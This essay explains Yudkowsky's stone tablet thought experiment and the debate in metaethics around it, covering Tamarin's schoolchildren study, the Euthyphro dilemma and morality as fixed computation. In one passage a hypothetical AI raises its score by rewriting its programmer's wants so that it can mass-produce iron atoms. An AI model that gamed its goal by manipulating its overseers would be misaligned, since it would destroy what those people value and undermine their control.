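# Yudkowsky's Stone Tablet Thought Experiment on Morality and Authority

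## What does the stone tablet thought experiment ask?

The stone tablet is a thought experiment about where morality gets its authority. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, introduced it in *The Moral Void*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 June 2008. He addressed readers who think that morality has a source beyond human beings, such as in the fabric of the universe or "in the structure of logic". He asked them to suppose that they could inspect this source, like an inscription on a stone tablet, and found the words "Pain Is Good". He asked what they would do then, and why they should obey an outside morality if it required them to kill people.

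The question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Two people who argue over whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient are doing ordinary ethics. They move to metaethics when one asks what "lying is wrong" is about and what could make it true or false. Yudkowsky challenges one kind of answer, external morality, the idea of a standard of right and wrong that holds independently of human minds and that humans might be unable to recognise.

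### From the job interview to the train tracks

Yudkowsky opens with a question he had once suggested, in a conversation about horrible job interviews, for people applying to work on "Friendly AI", his term for artificial intelligence that reliably does what is right: "Would you kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do?" A candidate who ticks "no" must state the circumstances in which he would not do the right thing, and one who ticks "yes" must state how inherently right the killing would have to be, and for how many babies. The question is uncomfortable largely because "inherently" suggests that an act could be right regardless of what it did to anyone.

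He then returns to a question he had asked the same readers a day earlier in *What Would You Do Without Morality?* (2008). He had asked them to imagine learning for certain that nothing is right and nothing is forbidden, and to say whether they would still tip cabdrivers or drag a child who had fainted off the train tracks. Many of those who replied expected to carry on much as before. A few thought they would do nothing at all, and some of these expected to die as a result. One reader remarked that nobody likes to announce in public that he would start stealing, which is a fair reason not to treat the replies as predictions of behaviour.

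Yudkowsky thinks the question is useful even to people who keep their moral beliefs. He gives the example of a young man in Vichy France who must either care for his mother or fight for the Resistance, and supposes that both choices are wrong. The young man still has to choose, so it makes sense to ask what he would do when he cannot avoid doing wrong.

Yudkowsky found it most interesting that nobody proposed to work out which behaviour would maximise their inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes reach later generations, through relatives as well as their own children) and then do that. Yet some people believe that this is all morality amounts to. Without the belief that it is moral, maximising genetic fitness has no appeal and would not even be much fun. By contrast, most people would probably pull the child off the tracks even without a moral justification.

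The contrast can test any proposed source of morality. Yudkowsky applies it to the idea that the meaning of life is to play non-zero-sum games, in which all the players can gain at once, because the universe has a built-in trend towards them. Someone who thinks the trend is moral will want to follow it. The test is to ask why anyone would still follow the trend if it continued but was no longer moral.

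### Tamarin's schoolchildren

Before introducing the tablet, Yudkowsky argues that an authority can switch off a person's moral judgment without the person noticing. He cites a study by the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin, which he dates to 1966. Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren aged 8 to 14 the biblical story of Joshua's conquest of Jericho, in which the Israelites kill the city's men and women, young and old, and asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. Another 168 children read a matching story about a "General Lin" in a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago. Most of the children in the first group approved of Joshua, while hardly any in the second approved of Lin.

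Mondoweiss' *A forgotten critic of Israeli society* (2015) is a separate account that draws on a collection of papers Tamarin published in 1973. Mondoweiss is an advocacy news site, so its account can't replace Tamarin's paper, but it is useful for checking the numbers.

| Story and source | Children | Approved | Partly approved or disapproved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua, in *The Moral Void* | 1,066 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
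| Joshua, in Mondoweiss | 1,066 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| General Lin, in both | 168 | 7% | 18% | 75% |

The two accounts give the same group sizes and the same approval figure for General Lin, but different figures for Joshua. This matters little to the main result, because approval differs between the stories by 53 percentage points on one set of figures and 59 on the other. Either gap is too large to attribute to chance in groups of this size.

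The cause of the difference between the groups is harder to identify. Yudkowsky concludes that religion gives children an off-switch that anyone can flip "just by saying the word 'God'". But in Tamarin's story, as Mondoweiss reports it, General Lin's "war-god" also commanded him to kill the inhabitants of the cities he conquered. Both groups therefore read about a massacre under divine orders, and the stories differed in whose god gave the order and whose ancestors carried it out. Tamarin presented the work as a study of "the influence of chauvinism on moral judgment", and he also asked the Joshua group whether the Israeli army should treat a conquered Arab village in the same way. National loyalty, years of lessons that presented Joshua as a hero, and reverence for scripture would all favor approval of Joshua's actions, and the design cannot separate their effects.

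The two sets of children also differed, since the Joshua children came from nine groups at several kinds of school and the Lin children came from one school in Tel Aviv. Total approval of Joshua varied widely by school, from about a third in two groups at left-wing kibbutzim to 95% among the boys at one religious school. But even a third is well above the 7% who approved of Lin, so the choice of school seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

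We also can't assume that every child who disapproved was still using their moral judgment. One girl criticised Joshua because, she said, Arabs are impure and anyone who enters an impure land will share their curse.

It is unclear how far this result generalizes. One reader of *The Moral Void* pointed out that adults reasonably teach children to defer, because children cannot yet judge many things for themselves. A child who accepts "God says so" about Jericho is following the same policy as a child who looks both ways because Mom says so. Thinking about God also need not make believers harsher. In *Thinking About God Discourages Dehumanization of Religious Outgroups*, Smith, Pasek and colleagues ran seven studies with a total of 2,323 participants. Six studies involved American Christians and one involved Israeli Jews. Participants who rated other ethnic and religious groups from both their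 own and God's point of view believed that God would see those groups as more human than they did. The studies measured attitudes, not approval of a massacre, but they count against the idea that the word "God" always affects people's judgments in the same way.

Tamarin's result supports a more modest claim than Yudkowsky's: many children judged the same killings very differently when the killers were their own people's heroes in their own scripture. This may be enough for the post's argument. Yudkowsky then asks his mostly secular readers whether they are sure they have no such off-switch themselves. He suggests that for some people the word "natural" is one. His example is Leon Kass of the US President's Council on Bioethics, whom he accuses of wanting people to die of old age, although a reader who looked for support found an interview in which Kass saw both sides and opposed the regulation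 of ageing research. Yudkowsky then suggests that "morality" might be an off-switch too, which leads to the tablet.

### The inscription and the wish

Yudkowsky's earlier question was what people would still care about if there were no morality. In the tablet thought experiment, morality exists but its content is horrible. Before readers decide whether they would obey it, he asks what they would have wanted the inscription to be, such as whether they would have preferred it to prescribe death from old age or to let everyone live as long as they choose. He then asks what they would write on the tablet if they could, and suggests, "Maybe you should just do that?"

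The wish matters because it reveals a standard that the reader already has. Anyone who is dismayed by "Pain Is Good" and can say what they would rather the tablet said is judging the inscription by a standard that did not come from the tablet.

This is a good observation, but it does not by itself justify the advice to "just do that." A patient can know exactly which diagnosis he wishes for, but the wish has no bearing on the disease. Several readers noticed this problem. One wrote that he could not choose to write a tablet from his own intuitions, because a psychopath could do the same. Another asked why people who feel free to make up what they ought to do should not make up physics too. Yudkowsky did not believe that wanting something makes it right, and his later account of morality as a kind of computation was partly meant to rule that out.

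Later in the post, Yudkowsky praises the theist who believes that God wills something terrible and defies him anyway, accepting damnation to rescue a slave. Yudkowsky thinks such courage depends on a false picture of the universe, so nobody should aim at it, but he is glad that humans are capable of it.

The post's wording has changed since early commenters quoted Yudkowsky as asking why anyone should listen to an external morality that "tells you to kill babies". The post now has "kill people". Yudkowsky mentions in the comments that he edited the article, but the edit he describes concerned Nietzsche.

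### Later versions

Yudkowsky came back to the idea in at least four more posts:

- 6 July 2008, *Is Morality Given?*: in a dialogue between two invented characters, Subhan and Obert, Subhan imagines a tablet with the words "Thou Shalt Murder" and no known justification.
- 18 July 2008, *Could Anything Be Right?*: the words are again "Thou shalt murder", this time "with absolutely no justification offered".
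- 29 July 2008, *The Meaning of Right*: a "great light in the sky" announces that pain is better than happiness, and Yudkowsky replies that following it would still be your own decision.
- 10 December 2012, *By Which It May Be Judged*: no "Stone Tablet" of rightness exists and none should, since physically rewriting it could not change what is right.

The light is a second image for the same idea. In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky writes of a morality that shines on people from outside, and says he is paraphrasing the novelist Terry Pratchett. In 2012 he used the light and the tablet together. Each stands for any source that states the external morality without giving reasons for it. His objection shifts a little from post to post. In June he asks why anyone should listen. In July he describes the tablets as explicitly lacking justification, and in 2012 he objects that someone could take a chisel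 to the tablet. He connects this last point with Plato's Euthyphro dilemma about whether the gods' love makes an act pious.

### Is the tablet true?

A person can refuse the tablet without rejecting moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. A realist who condemns slavery thinks it was wrong even in a society where everybody took it for granted. An anti-realist denies that there are such independent moral truths. One reader of *The Moral Void*, for example, argued that nobody can truly call killing wrong, and that people can only report that they disapprove of it. Non-naturalism is the form of moral realism on which moral facts are not natural facts and have no causal effects. A non-naturalist who condemns torture thinks that instruments might record the victim's pain but could never detect the wrongness, which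 is a further fact that causes nothing. This is close to external morality as Yudkowsky describes it, because the whole human species might have missed a fact that never affects a human brain.

Whether refusal tells against any of these views depends on something Yudkowsky leaves unsettled, namely whether the inscription is true.

If the tablet is testimony, it is a report about what is right, and the report could be false. Anyone who has been in pain has excellent grounds for thinking that "Pain Is Good" is mistaken, and can reject it as they would reject "2 + 2 = 5". A moral realist can consistently do this, since he believes that there is a moral truth and that the tablet is wrong about it. The missing justification matters a great deal on this reading, but the same problem arises outside ethics. As one commenter noted, a mathematician would be in the same position if given a tablet of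 surprising theorems without proofs.

Suppose instead that the tablet is true by stipulation, so the reader must accept that pain is good, or that you ought to murder, and cannot appeal to the chance of error. Yudkowsky's question "why should you even listen?" then becomes very odd. A commenter restated it as "if you should kill babies, why should you do it?", where the first half seems to answer the second. Another reader could not imagine being convinced and still refusing to follow the tablet, because being convinced seemed to mean surrendering to that morality "by definition".

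Yudkowsky once reasoned this way himself. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he recalls thinking in 1999 that morality might require the extermination of the human species. If it did, he thought, extinction was by definition what should happen, and he saw no virtue in opposing it. He wrote the July posts partly as arguments he wished he could have given his younger self.

The stipulation may not make sense. If basic moral truths are like truths of arithmetic, then "suppose murder is right" is like "suppose seven is an even number". A commenter raised a similar objection to any tablet located in mathematics, arguing that assuming the tablet differs from what it really is creates a contradiction, from which anything follows.

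Yudkowsky's wording allows two readings. "If an external objective morality tells you to kill people" seems to stipulate that killing is right, while a slab that reads "Thou Shalt Murder", with no known justification, seems to be only weak testimony that it is. His readers divided along the same lines. One took the tablet to state what is right, and said that if it read "Pain Is Good" he would conclude that his intuition was wrong, because following the true morality is what "morality" means. Another considered commands that only express what powerful beings want, and said that if the Aztec gods turned out to be real he would have a duty to defy them, since power does not confer moral authority.

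## How does the argument extend the Euthyphro dilemma?

A reader who would obey the tablet because following the true morality is "what morality means" treats the tablet much as some believers treat God. Plato raised a problem with that attitude, and Yudkowsky applies the same problem to a morality that doesn't depend on God.

### Plato's question and the theist's answer

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, the title character is prosecuting his father for murder and feels sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro eventually answers that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it (10a).

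In Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines piety as what is dear to the gods, but he also says that the gods love a pious act because it is pious. Socrates shows that these claims conflict. He points out that a thing is being carried because someone carries it, and likewise a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. If piety were simply being dear to the gods, their love would explain the piety and the piety would explain their love, which is circular. So being loved by the gods can't be what piety is, even if the gods love all pious acts and no others.

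Later philosophers asked the same question about one God and his commands. In *Euthyphro Dilemma*, Miller sets out two options. Either acts are right or wrong independently of God's commands, or his commands make them so. If they are right or wrong independently, God knows morality and passes it on, but he is not its source. Some theists think this compromises his power or sovereignty. It also contradicts divine command theory, the view that God's commands create our obligations.

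The problems are worse if God's commands do create moral obligations. Calling God good then seems to mean only that he meets a standard he set himself, and torturing a child would become obligatory if he commanded it. Morality is also arbitrary if he has no reasons for his commands, while any reasons he does have seem able to make the act right without him.

The strongest theist reply comes from Adams (1979), who in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again* identifies wrongness with being contrary to the commands of a loving God. This is a claim about the nature of wrongness rather than a definition of the word, so atheists can use "wrong" competently without knowing what wrongness is, just as people talked about water long before anyone knew that it was H2O. A loving God would not command cruelty for its own sake, and if God did command it, Adams would not call it wrong to disobey.

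Mark Murphy explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) how this view handles the other objections. The view covers only obligation, not goodness, which Adams later understood partly as likeness to God. God can therefore be good before he commands anything, and can have reasons for his commands. On this view, he forbids torture because it is incompatible with love, which belongs to his nature.

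Critics still ask what the command adds. If God forbids torture because it is cruel, the cruelty alone may be enough to make it wrong. Miller suggests in reply that reasons often conflict and a command can settle the conflict. Sullivan, in *Why Adams Needs to Modify His Divine-Command Theory One More Time*, argues that the theory still makes morality implausibly arbitrary. Carson (2012), in *Divine will/divine command moral theories and the problem of arbitrariness*, thinks that people have reasons to conform to God's preferences even if these are somewhat arbitrary. Other critics object to the conditional "if God commanded torture, torture would be obligatory", whether or not God could ever command it. Yudkowsky's question about a tablet that prescribes murder has the same form.

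A defender of the tablet cannot appeal to a loving author, as Adams does, because a slab has no character. The defender could add that a tablet binds people only if its contents are loving, but then the love would explain the obligation and the stone would be unnecessary.

The appeal to God's unchanging nature has a closer parallel. A defender of the tablet can argue that basic moral truths are as necessary as those of arithmetic, so a true tablet could never have read "Thou Shalt Murder". This is a reasonable reply, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a truth may be necessary and still need explaining. The reply also makes the tablet testimony about what is right, which it cannot change, just as Euthyphro's gods respond to what is pious. A moral realist can accept this, but it contradicts the view that the carving itself could make murder right.

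### Substituting "morality" for "God"

In *Is Morality Given?*, Subhan holds that morality is a kind of preference, and Obert holds that it is a given that wanting cannot change. Yudkowsky warns at the start that neither character speaks for him and that they represent different sides of questions he hopes to answer. A flaw in Subhan's reasoning is therefore not necessarily a flaw in Yudkowsky's, though Yudkowsky reused parts of that reasoning in his own voice twelve days later.

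Subhan goes through the old argument about God and gets Obert to agree that it works. He then says that it also refutes any morality beyond human preference: "Just substitute 'morality' for 'God' in the argument!"

Substituting morality for God in the dilemma fails if taken literally. One can sensibly ask whether an act is right because God commands it, since God's commanding it and its being right seem to be two different facts. Asking whether an act is right because morality requires it makes much less sense, since "morality requires it" is just another way to say that it is right. Subhan needs a morality that one could identify as something else, such as an inscription, a trend of the universe or a structure of logic, before asking whether to obey it. The tablet provides one, but a realist need not accept that morality is like the tablet.

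The philosopher Jason Kawall had already published a more careful version of the argument in *Moral Realism and Arbitrariness* (2005). Suppose that the moral facts about generosity give certain weights to how much and how often a person gives. Morality*, one of his invented rivals to morality, gives slightly more weight to frequency and slightly less to amount. It is morally better to be generous, and morally* better to be generous*. The realist insists that only the first standard is morality, but can't explain why the moral facts are as they are, just as the believer can't explain why God prefers what he prefers. The realist therefore needs a reason to follow morality rather than morality*. A reason from within morality is circular, and a reason from another standpoint, such as rationality, raises the same question about that standpoint.

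Yudkowsky's two July posts contain at least three arguments of this general kind, and they are not equally good.

### Choosing to obey

Subhan's own use of the substitution turns on the fact that obedience is a choice.

1. Anyone who obeys a god, a tablet or a structure of logic has decided to obey it.
2. People are responsible for what they decide to do.
3. So obeying the tablet does not remove responsibility.
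4. People's decisions come from their own preferences.
5. So there is no morality outside or above human preference.

The argument is sound up to its conclusion about responsibility. Obert accepts this part and says it applies equally to orders from parents, governments or "some kind of hypothetical superintelligence". But he rejects the final step. He says a pill that made him prefer murder would change his preference, but murder would still be wrong.

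He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. A juror uses her own brain and acts on her own motives when she decides whether to go by the evidence, but nobody infers that the defendant's guilt consists in what she prefers. We can't tell whether something depends on me from the fact that I choose how to respond to it.

The comparison with evidence has a limit, though. Kawall discusses a similar comparison by the moral realist Russ Shafer-Landau, who thinks the fact that two and two are four is itself a reason to believe it, whatever one's goals. Kawall answers that the reason comes from the nature of belief. To believe something is to believe that it is true, but action has no such tie to rightness. A musician, for example, tunes his guitar for the sake of the sound. This seems correct, and it makes "why obey?" a more natural question than "why believe what is true?" But it concerns whether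 a person must care about morality, and does not support the claim that morality is made of preferences.

Obert also turns the question on Subhan, asking why he should care about human preferences. He borrows the philosopher G. E. Moore's open question argument, which holds that for any proposed definition of "good", one can still sensibly ask whether the thing defined is good. If asking "why obey this?" defeats the tablet's authority, it ought to defeat the authority of human preferences too.

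Clarke-Doane, in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology*, develops this into a general argument. Moore argued against defining goodness in descriptive terms, such as "what is natural". Clarke-Doane thinks the question of what to do stays open even after we settle the evaluative facts. Even if everyone agreed about what we ought to do, all things considered, we could still define a rival standard, ought*, that differs in some cases. We ought to do what we ought to do, and we ought* to do what we ought* to do, so neither standard can settle which of them to follow. He concludes that what to do is not a question of fact.

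Clarke-Doane denies that anything goes as a result, because practical reasoning can settle such questions where facts cannot. His view supports Subhan's claim that reading a true tablet would still leave a decision to make, but it does not support Subhan's conclusion. Clarke-Doane allows that there may be plenty of moral facts, and on his view facts about a person's preferences leave that person with just as much to decide.

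Even here, a realist can reply that someone who has truly concluded that he ought, all things considered, to pull a child off the train tracks, and then wonders whether to do it, may not have finished deciding what he ought to do. Clarke-Doane's argument depends on there being something further to wonder about, and it is hard to say what that would be without using "ought" again.

### The Space Cannibals

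Subhan's second argument starts with aliens called the Space Cannibals, who evolved from carnivores and find killing fun. Scrupulous oath-keeping and vengeance contracts with private assassination companies hold their society together. When they execute someone for driving through a traffic light, they bid against each other for the right to tear out the offender's throat. No fact or argument would convince them that murder is wrong, or make them want to change themselves so that they could see that it is.

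1. Beings like the Space Cannibals are possible.
2. If morality is independent of minds, these beings are mistaken and nothing can correct them.
3. Humans might then also be mistaken beyond correction, even about murder.
4. A morality that humans could never recognise is no different from a stone tablet that reads "Thou Shalt Murder" with no known justification.
5. So a morality independent of minds has no more authority than such a tablet.

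Subhan argues that the aliens are possible because a mind is a physical device. For any mind that values an outcome, there could be another that disvalues it equally, and no argument can make the device do something else. Obert is doubtful but grants the point. When Subhan asks where the cannibals go wrong, Obert guesses that they have "a bad axiom".

The guess is more plausible than it sounds. Paul Gowder, a commenter, pointed out that there are also possible minds that do mathematics and logic differently or weigh evidence differently. If a mind that nobody can correct casts doubt on morality, it should cast doubt on arithmetic too. Another reader replied that most of those minds would die out, because bad arithmetic makes it harder to survive. That reader may be right, but this would only explain why surviving creatures agree about arithmetic, without explaining what makes it true.

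Subhan next asks whether it is logically possible that humans are wrong about murder and the cannibals are right. If Obert says no, Subhan argues, he has admitted that human nature determines human morality. This is a mistake, because it is also logically impossible for seven to be even, and that doesn't mean human brains make it odd.

Adams distinguishes between what might be true for all we know and what could have been true. The Gospels mention a tax collector called Levi and an apostle called Matthew, and nobody knows whether they were the same man. But if they were one man, they could not have been two, because nothing can fail to be identical with itself. A realist can likewise admit, out of humility, that humans might be wrong about murder, while holding that if murder is wrong, it could not have been right.

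The comparison with the tablet confuses being fallible with having no justification. The imagined inscription comes with no reasons, whereas there are many reasons to believe that murder is wrong, beginning with what it does to the victim. A historian can admit that all the surviving documents might be forgeries without reducing her account to a guess. The comparison is fair only to a morality completely cut off from anything humans could appreciate as a reason, and it is doubtful that this would be a morality.

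### What the word "morality" can refer to

Yudkowsky pursues that doubt in *Could Anything Be Right?* by arguing against his younger self. In 1999, he believed that he had no information at all about morality, and he would have accepted human extinction if morality required it. He did not trust his moral feelings because evolution had produced them. He expected a superintelligent AI to reason its way to the answer, even if it began with no moral ideas.

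By 2008 he thought this position made no sense. Nobody can write a program to find something they know nothing about. Making the program more intelligent does not help, because its designers still have to give it a procedure that is more likely than others to produce the answer. He saw a deeper problem with the word "right" itself. He takes an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a person who believes that "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all, not even false ones. Someone who knows nothing about "right" is in the same position, so saying that he doesn't know what is right means no more than saying that he doesn't know what is "wakalixes".

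1. People can be wrong about a subject only if they get enough right for their words to be about it.
2. Imagine a standard that humans do not perceive, and that no argument could lead them to adopt, even indirectly by way of a new method for finding out what is right.
3. Nothing that humans think or do connects their word "morality" with that standard.
4. So the standard is not morality, and is at best a tablet with a command on it.

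This is the best of the three arguments. It explains why the young Yudkowsky's willingness to accept extinction was confused and not just grim, because he had removed from the meaning of "should" everything he could have used to understand what he was accepting. The argument also allows for a great deal of error. Yudkowsky says a scientist may change her mind even about what counts as evidence, provided that something already in her can recognise the better definition.

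The argument may still claim too much, because words can refer to things whose nature the speaker couldn't identify. In an example that Adams takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, English speakers in 1750 talked about water but could not have told it from an alien liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical formula. The alien liquid would still not have been water. Wrongness might likewise have a hidden nature. But those speakers had samples of water in their rivers and wells, and a theory on which none of the samples was water would have been about something else. Cruelty and murder are our samples of wrongness. A morality could surprise us about some of them, but one that reversed nearly all of them and gave no reason we could follow would seem to be about something other than wrongness, as with Davidson's desert beavers.

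One commenter objected that this confuses being unknowable with being arbitrary. He argued that our moral intuitions are as arbitrary as the tablet's commands because we discovered both rather than chose them, and that it hardly matters that we found the intuitions in our DNA and the commands on a stone. He is right that the argument does not justify our intuitions, since it uses them only to identify what we are talking about.

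If a speaker's starting points help to fix what "right" means, the Space Cannibals may be answering a different question rather than getting morality wrong, which is awkward for Subhan. Yudkowsky allows for this when he writes that an empty superintelligence might "be asking a different question" in working out what to do next.

### Evolution and coincidence

Subhan also argues that parental love and sexual romance are obvious products of natural selection, so if morality is independent of human nature, it is a remarkable coincidence that love is good and that happiness is better than pain. Obert suggests that humans were lucky enough to evolve in step with morality, but then concedes that this isn't very plausible.

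A commenter called Dynamically Linked thought the argument could be stronger. He wrote that game theory, evolutionary psychology and the spread of ideas between people completely explain why murder seems wrong to us, and so they "screen off" that impression from any independent moral truth. Similarly, once you know that someone has glued a barometer at "storm", you can't use it to learn about the weather. On this view, we not only lack an account of how we know what is right but also have positive grounds for thinking that our moral impressions carry no information about it.

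Another commenter, Constant, applied the argument to the belief that five is a prime number. Evolution and experience explain that belief too, but people experienced failing to factorise five because five is prime, so the fact is part of the explanation. Constant suggested that morality might work similarly if it is a kind of intuitive game theory, since which strategies succeed is not a matter of opinion. This is a good answer for realists who identify moral facts with facts about which strategies succeed. It doesn't help non-naturalists, who hold that moral facts cause nothing and so can't have shaped anyone's experience.

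Non-naturalists have other replies. Clarke-Doane discusses a principle called Modal Security. Roughly, it says that evidence that doesn't count directly against a belief's content can undermine the belief only by giving reason to think that it could easily have been false or that people would have held it even if it were false. If murder could not have been right, and evolution was always likely to make humans condemn it, the evolutionary story may give no reason to think either. Cutter's *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism* makes the more drastic suggestion that realists may do best to accept that the natural world is in some sense ordered towards the good. Obert would then not be relying on luck, but few of Yudkowsky's readers would accept that view. The coincidence remains a serious problem for external morality, and unlike the tablet objection, it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to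 a horrible command.

### What Obert keeps

By the end of the dialogue, Obert admits that Subhan has the advantage on questions about what exists, and that preferences are much easier to fit into "a universe of quarks". But he still holds that wanting to murder someone does not make it right. In his view, changing a mind can change what it prefers, and even what it believes to be right, but not what is right.

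Subhan accuses Obert of arguing from definitions, and later of rejecting a theory because he dislikes its consequences. Neither charge is quite fair. A theory of morality has to account for the fact that people can be wrong about right and wrong, and can improve, just as a theory of vision has to account for illusions. Subhan's arguments count at most against a morality that has no connection with human minds. They don't show that morality is preference, because there may be other possibilities. Obert calls Subhan's theory "an incomplete reduction", one that explains what people want but leaves out what stays the same when their wants change. Yudkowsky tried to restore this missing part in his account of rightness as a fixed computation, published three weeks later.

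## If morality is not on a tablet, what does Yudkowsky say it is?

Obert wanted a theory on which murder stays wrong even if someone starts to want it. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky argues that "right" stands for a specific, very long question about what happens to people. The question exists only in human brains, but changing a brain doesn't change the answer. He reaches this view by examining how people reason about what they should do, and then what sort of mechanism would reason that way.

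### From the child back to the button

A train is heading for a child on the tracks, and a switch will stop it. If someone ought to flip the switch and can do so only by pulling a string, he ought to pull the string. If a button pulls the string, he ought to press the button. "Should" passes backward from an outcome to whatever causes it. Yudkowsky thinks this holds even in moralities based on duty, because anyone with a duty to save the child has a duty to press the button.

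He had never doubted this, even in the years when he thought human life might turn out to have no value. He had never considered that one might have to save the child and yet not press the button. He also would not have accepted "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" as the whole of morality. Someone who knew nothing about morality would have no grounds for rejecting that rule, so the young Yudkowsky must have known something about it.

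Passing "should" backward doesn't explain where the first "should" comes from. A thief might argue that you should hand over your wallet because he will then have your money, as he should. Yudkowsky calls this a "moral mugging", and the defence is to ask why the thief should have the money. But one can also ask why the child should live. If the answer is that she may become a great scientist, the next question is why that matters. If the answer is a general rule that children should live, the rule needs a justification too.

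### A machine that saves children

Yudkowsky's answer starts with a simple machine built to save children, so its first "should" is part of its design. The machine has a model of its surroundings and runs two searches. One works forward from the actions available to it, marking every situation it could reach. The other works backward from situations in which a child lives, marking whatever produces them as "leads-to-child-living". Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out.

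Suppose that jumping in the air would save the child. This fact is partly physical, because it depends on how the world works, and partly logical, because it depends on the result of the procedure "trace back from situations where the child lives" in a world that works that way. The fact can hold even if the jump never happens. If stomping would also work and the machine stomps instead, it is still true that jumping would have saved the child.

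No instrument could detect "leads-to-child-living" in the jump itself. To show that such a property can still be real, Yudkowsky imagines people who automatically see what remainder a group of objects leaves on division by five. To them, 17 pebbles look "remainder-2-ish". They would be right that the remainder is 2 and not 3, even if they mistook it for an extra physical attribute like electric charge.

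In humans, "should" works like the machine's label but stands for far more, including whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and control their own lives, whether there was justice, and many other things that nobody could list in full. It also covers the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them. A slave owner's present opinions therefore only approximate what is right, and they can be badly wrong.

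### The pill

This still leaves two ways to understand the word "right", which we can write as functions:

- Right(person, situation): find out what this person values, and judge the situation by that.
- Right(situation): judge the situation by one particular standard, whoever is judging.

Yudkowsky means the second, a one-place function. He imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people, and that he then kills a stranger.

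| Function | Standard after the pill | Verdict on the killing |
|---|---|---|
| Right(person, situation) | His new values, which favour killing | Right |
| Right(situation) | The same as before: did anyone die, are people happy, and so on | Wrong |

The two functions give different answers only after someone takes the pill. The one-place function gives the answer nearly everyone expects, because it does not take the killer's state of mind as an input. Yudkowsky accepts that he might kill people after taking the pill, but says something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

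Yudkowsky (2008) uses ice cream to distinguish morality from taste in *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*. Suppose he chooses rocky road over almond praline because he prefers walnuts to almonds. If he came to prefer almonds, it would be right for him to choose the praline, so his preference is part of the justification. But murder would not become right if he came to prefer it. His brain produces both judgments, but his state of mind is part of the justification only for the one about ice cream.

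### Two calculators

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing the theory as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) and explained his objection using the AI design problem that had led him to his view.

Suppose a programmer tells an AI to "do what I want", and the AI scores outcomes by how much there is of what he wants and how strongly he wants it. Twenty units of something he wants weakly score 20, and thirty units of something he wants strongly score 60. If the first thing is hard to get, the AI can score higher by changing the programmer so that he strongly wants something easy to make, such as iron atoms. It would then follow its instruction by making a great many of them, and destroy everything he used to care about.

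Yudkowsky argues that no patch will fix this design. For example, if the programmers forbid the AI to change them, it can't even talk to them, since conversation changes people. One reader proposed defining the programmers' wants by what happened before the AI started running. This is close to Yudkowsky's own solution because it sets the standard in advance. But a plain record of past wants would preserve past mistakes, and Yudkowsky's standard has to leave room for people to learn better.

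He compares the AI to a strange calculator. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", an ordinary calculator works out "What is 2 + 3?" and can get it wrong. The strange one works out "What does this calculator output when you press '2', '+' and '3'?", so any number it displays is correct. A person who meant "whatever I decide" by "right" would be like the strange calculator and could never make a moral mistake. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the ordinary calculator, except that they can't print out their own question.

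Ord then asked what determines the content of the question. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that her question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to those arguments, and that "should" refers to where they would lead her. This position is closer to Ord's summary than Yudkowsky first suggested. The remaining difference is clear in the pill example, where a fully informed man who had taken the pill would still try to kill.

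But an argument, like a pill, changes what people want, so Yudkowsky needs a way to tell learning from tampering. He counts new facts as learning and drugs as tampering, and he admits that this is a moral judgment. He also concedes that people who heard the same arguments in a different order might end up with different values. If so, only the starting point and the rules for moving on from it are fixed, and there may be no single answer at the end. This seems to me the least finished part of the account.

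### Why rightness is logical

In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky develops the point about taking a chisel to the tablet into an argument about what kind of thing this standard is.

1. Imagine rewriting a great stone tablet, or changing any other physical object, so that it approves of killing babies.
2. Killing babies would still be wrong.
3. So the standard of right and wrong does not depend on the state of any physical object.
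4. If we can't coherently imagine a world in which something is false, it is a truth of logic.
5. So what is right is a matter of logic and not of physics.

Physical facts, such as whether there is a child on the tracks, still affect what is right in a particular case. Yudkowsky compares this to seeing two apples and three apples on a table and multiplying the numbers. The product is six, although nobody would find a six by grinding up the table. In his moral example, three people find a pie that belongs to no one. A fair division gives each of them a third, and one of them can't change this by using the word "fair" to mean that he gets the whole pie.

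Step 4 is the weak step. If Putnam is right, water is H2O in every possible world, but logicians could not have discovered this without chemistry. A non-naturalist can likewise hold that basic moral truths are necessary without holding that they are about a computation. So the argument shows that no carving could make murder right, but the claim that morality is a computation still depends on the 2008 posts.

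The argument also seems to contradict *The Moral Void*. In that 2008 essay, Yudkowsky asked people who found morality "in the structure of logic" why they should obey it, but four years later he also located morality in logic.

I think the two positions are compatible. Logic contains a function that ranks outcomes by happiness, freedom and so on, and another that ranks them by the number of paperclips. Logic doesn't determine which one we should follow. We pick out the first because it ranks things by what we already care about. Yudkowsky says something similar in 2012 when he describes axioms as "pointers" to what a conversation is about. The reader of the 2008 tablet finds a command and must ask what it has to do with right and wrong. The 2012 function doesn't raise that question, because it is what the reader was already asking about.

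The function takes account of arguments that nobody has heard yet, so its results could surprise us, and a tablet that read "Pain Is Good" could in principle match one of them. But then some arguments for the inscription would persuade us, and it would be reasonable to ask for them before hurting anyone.

### Dai and Pigliucci on logic

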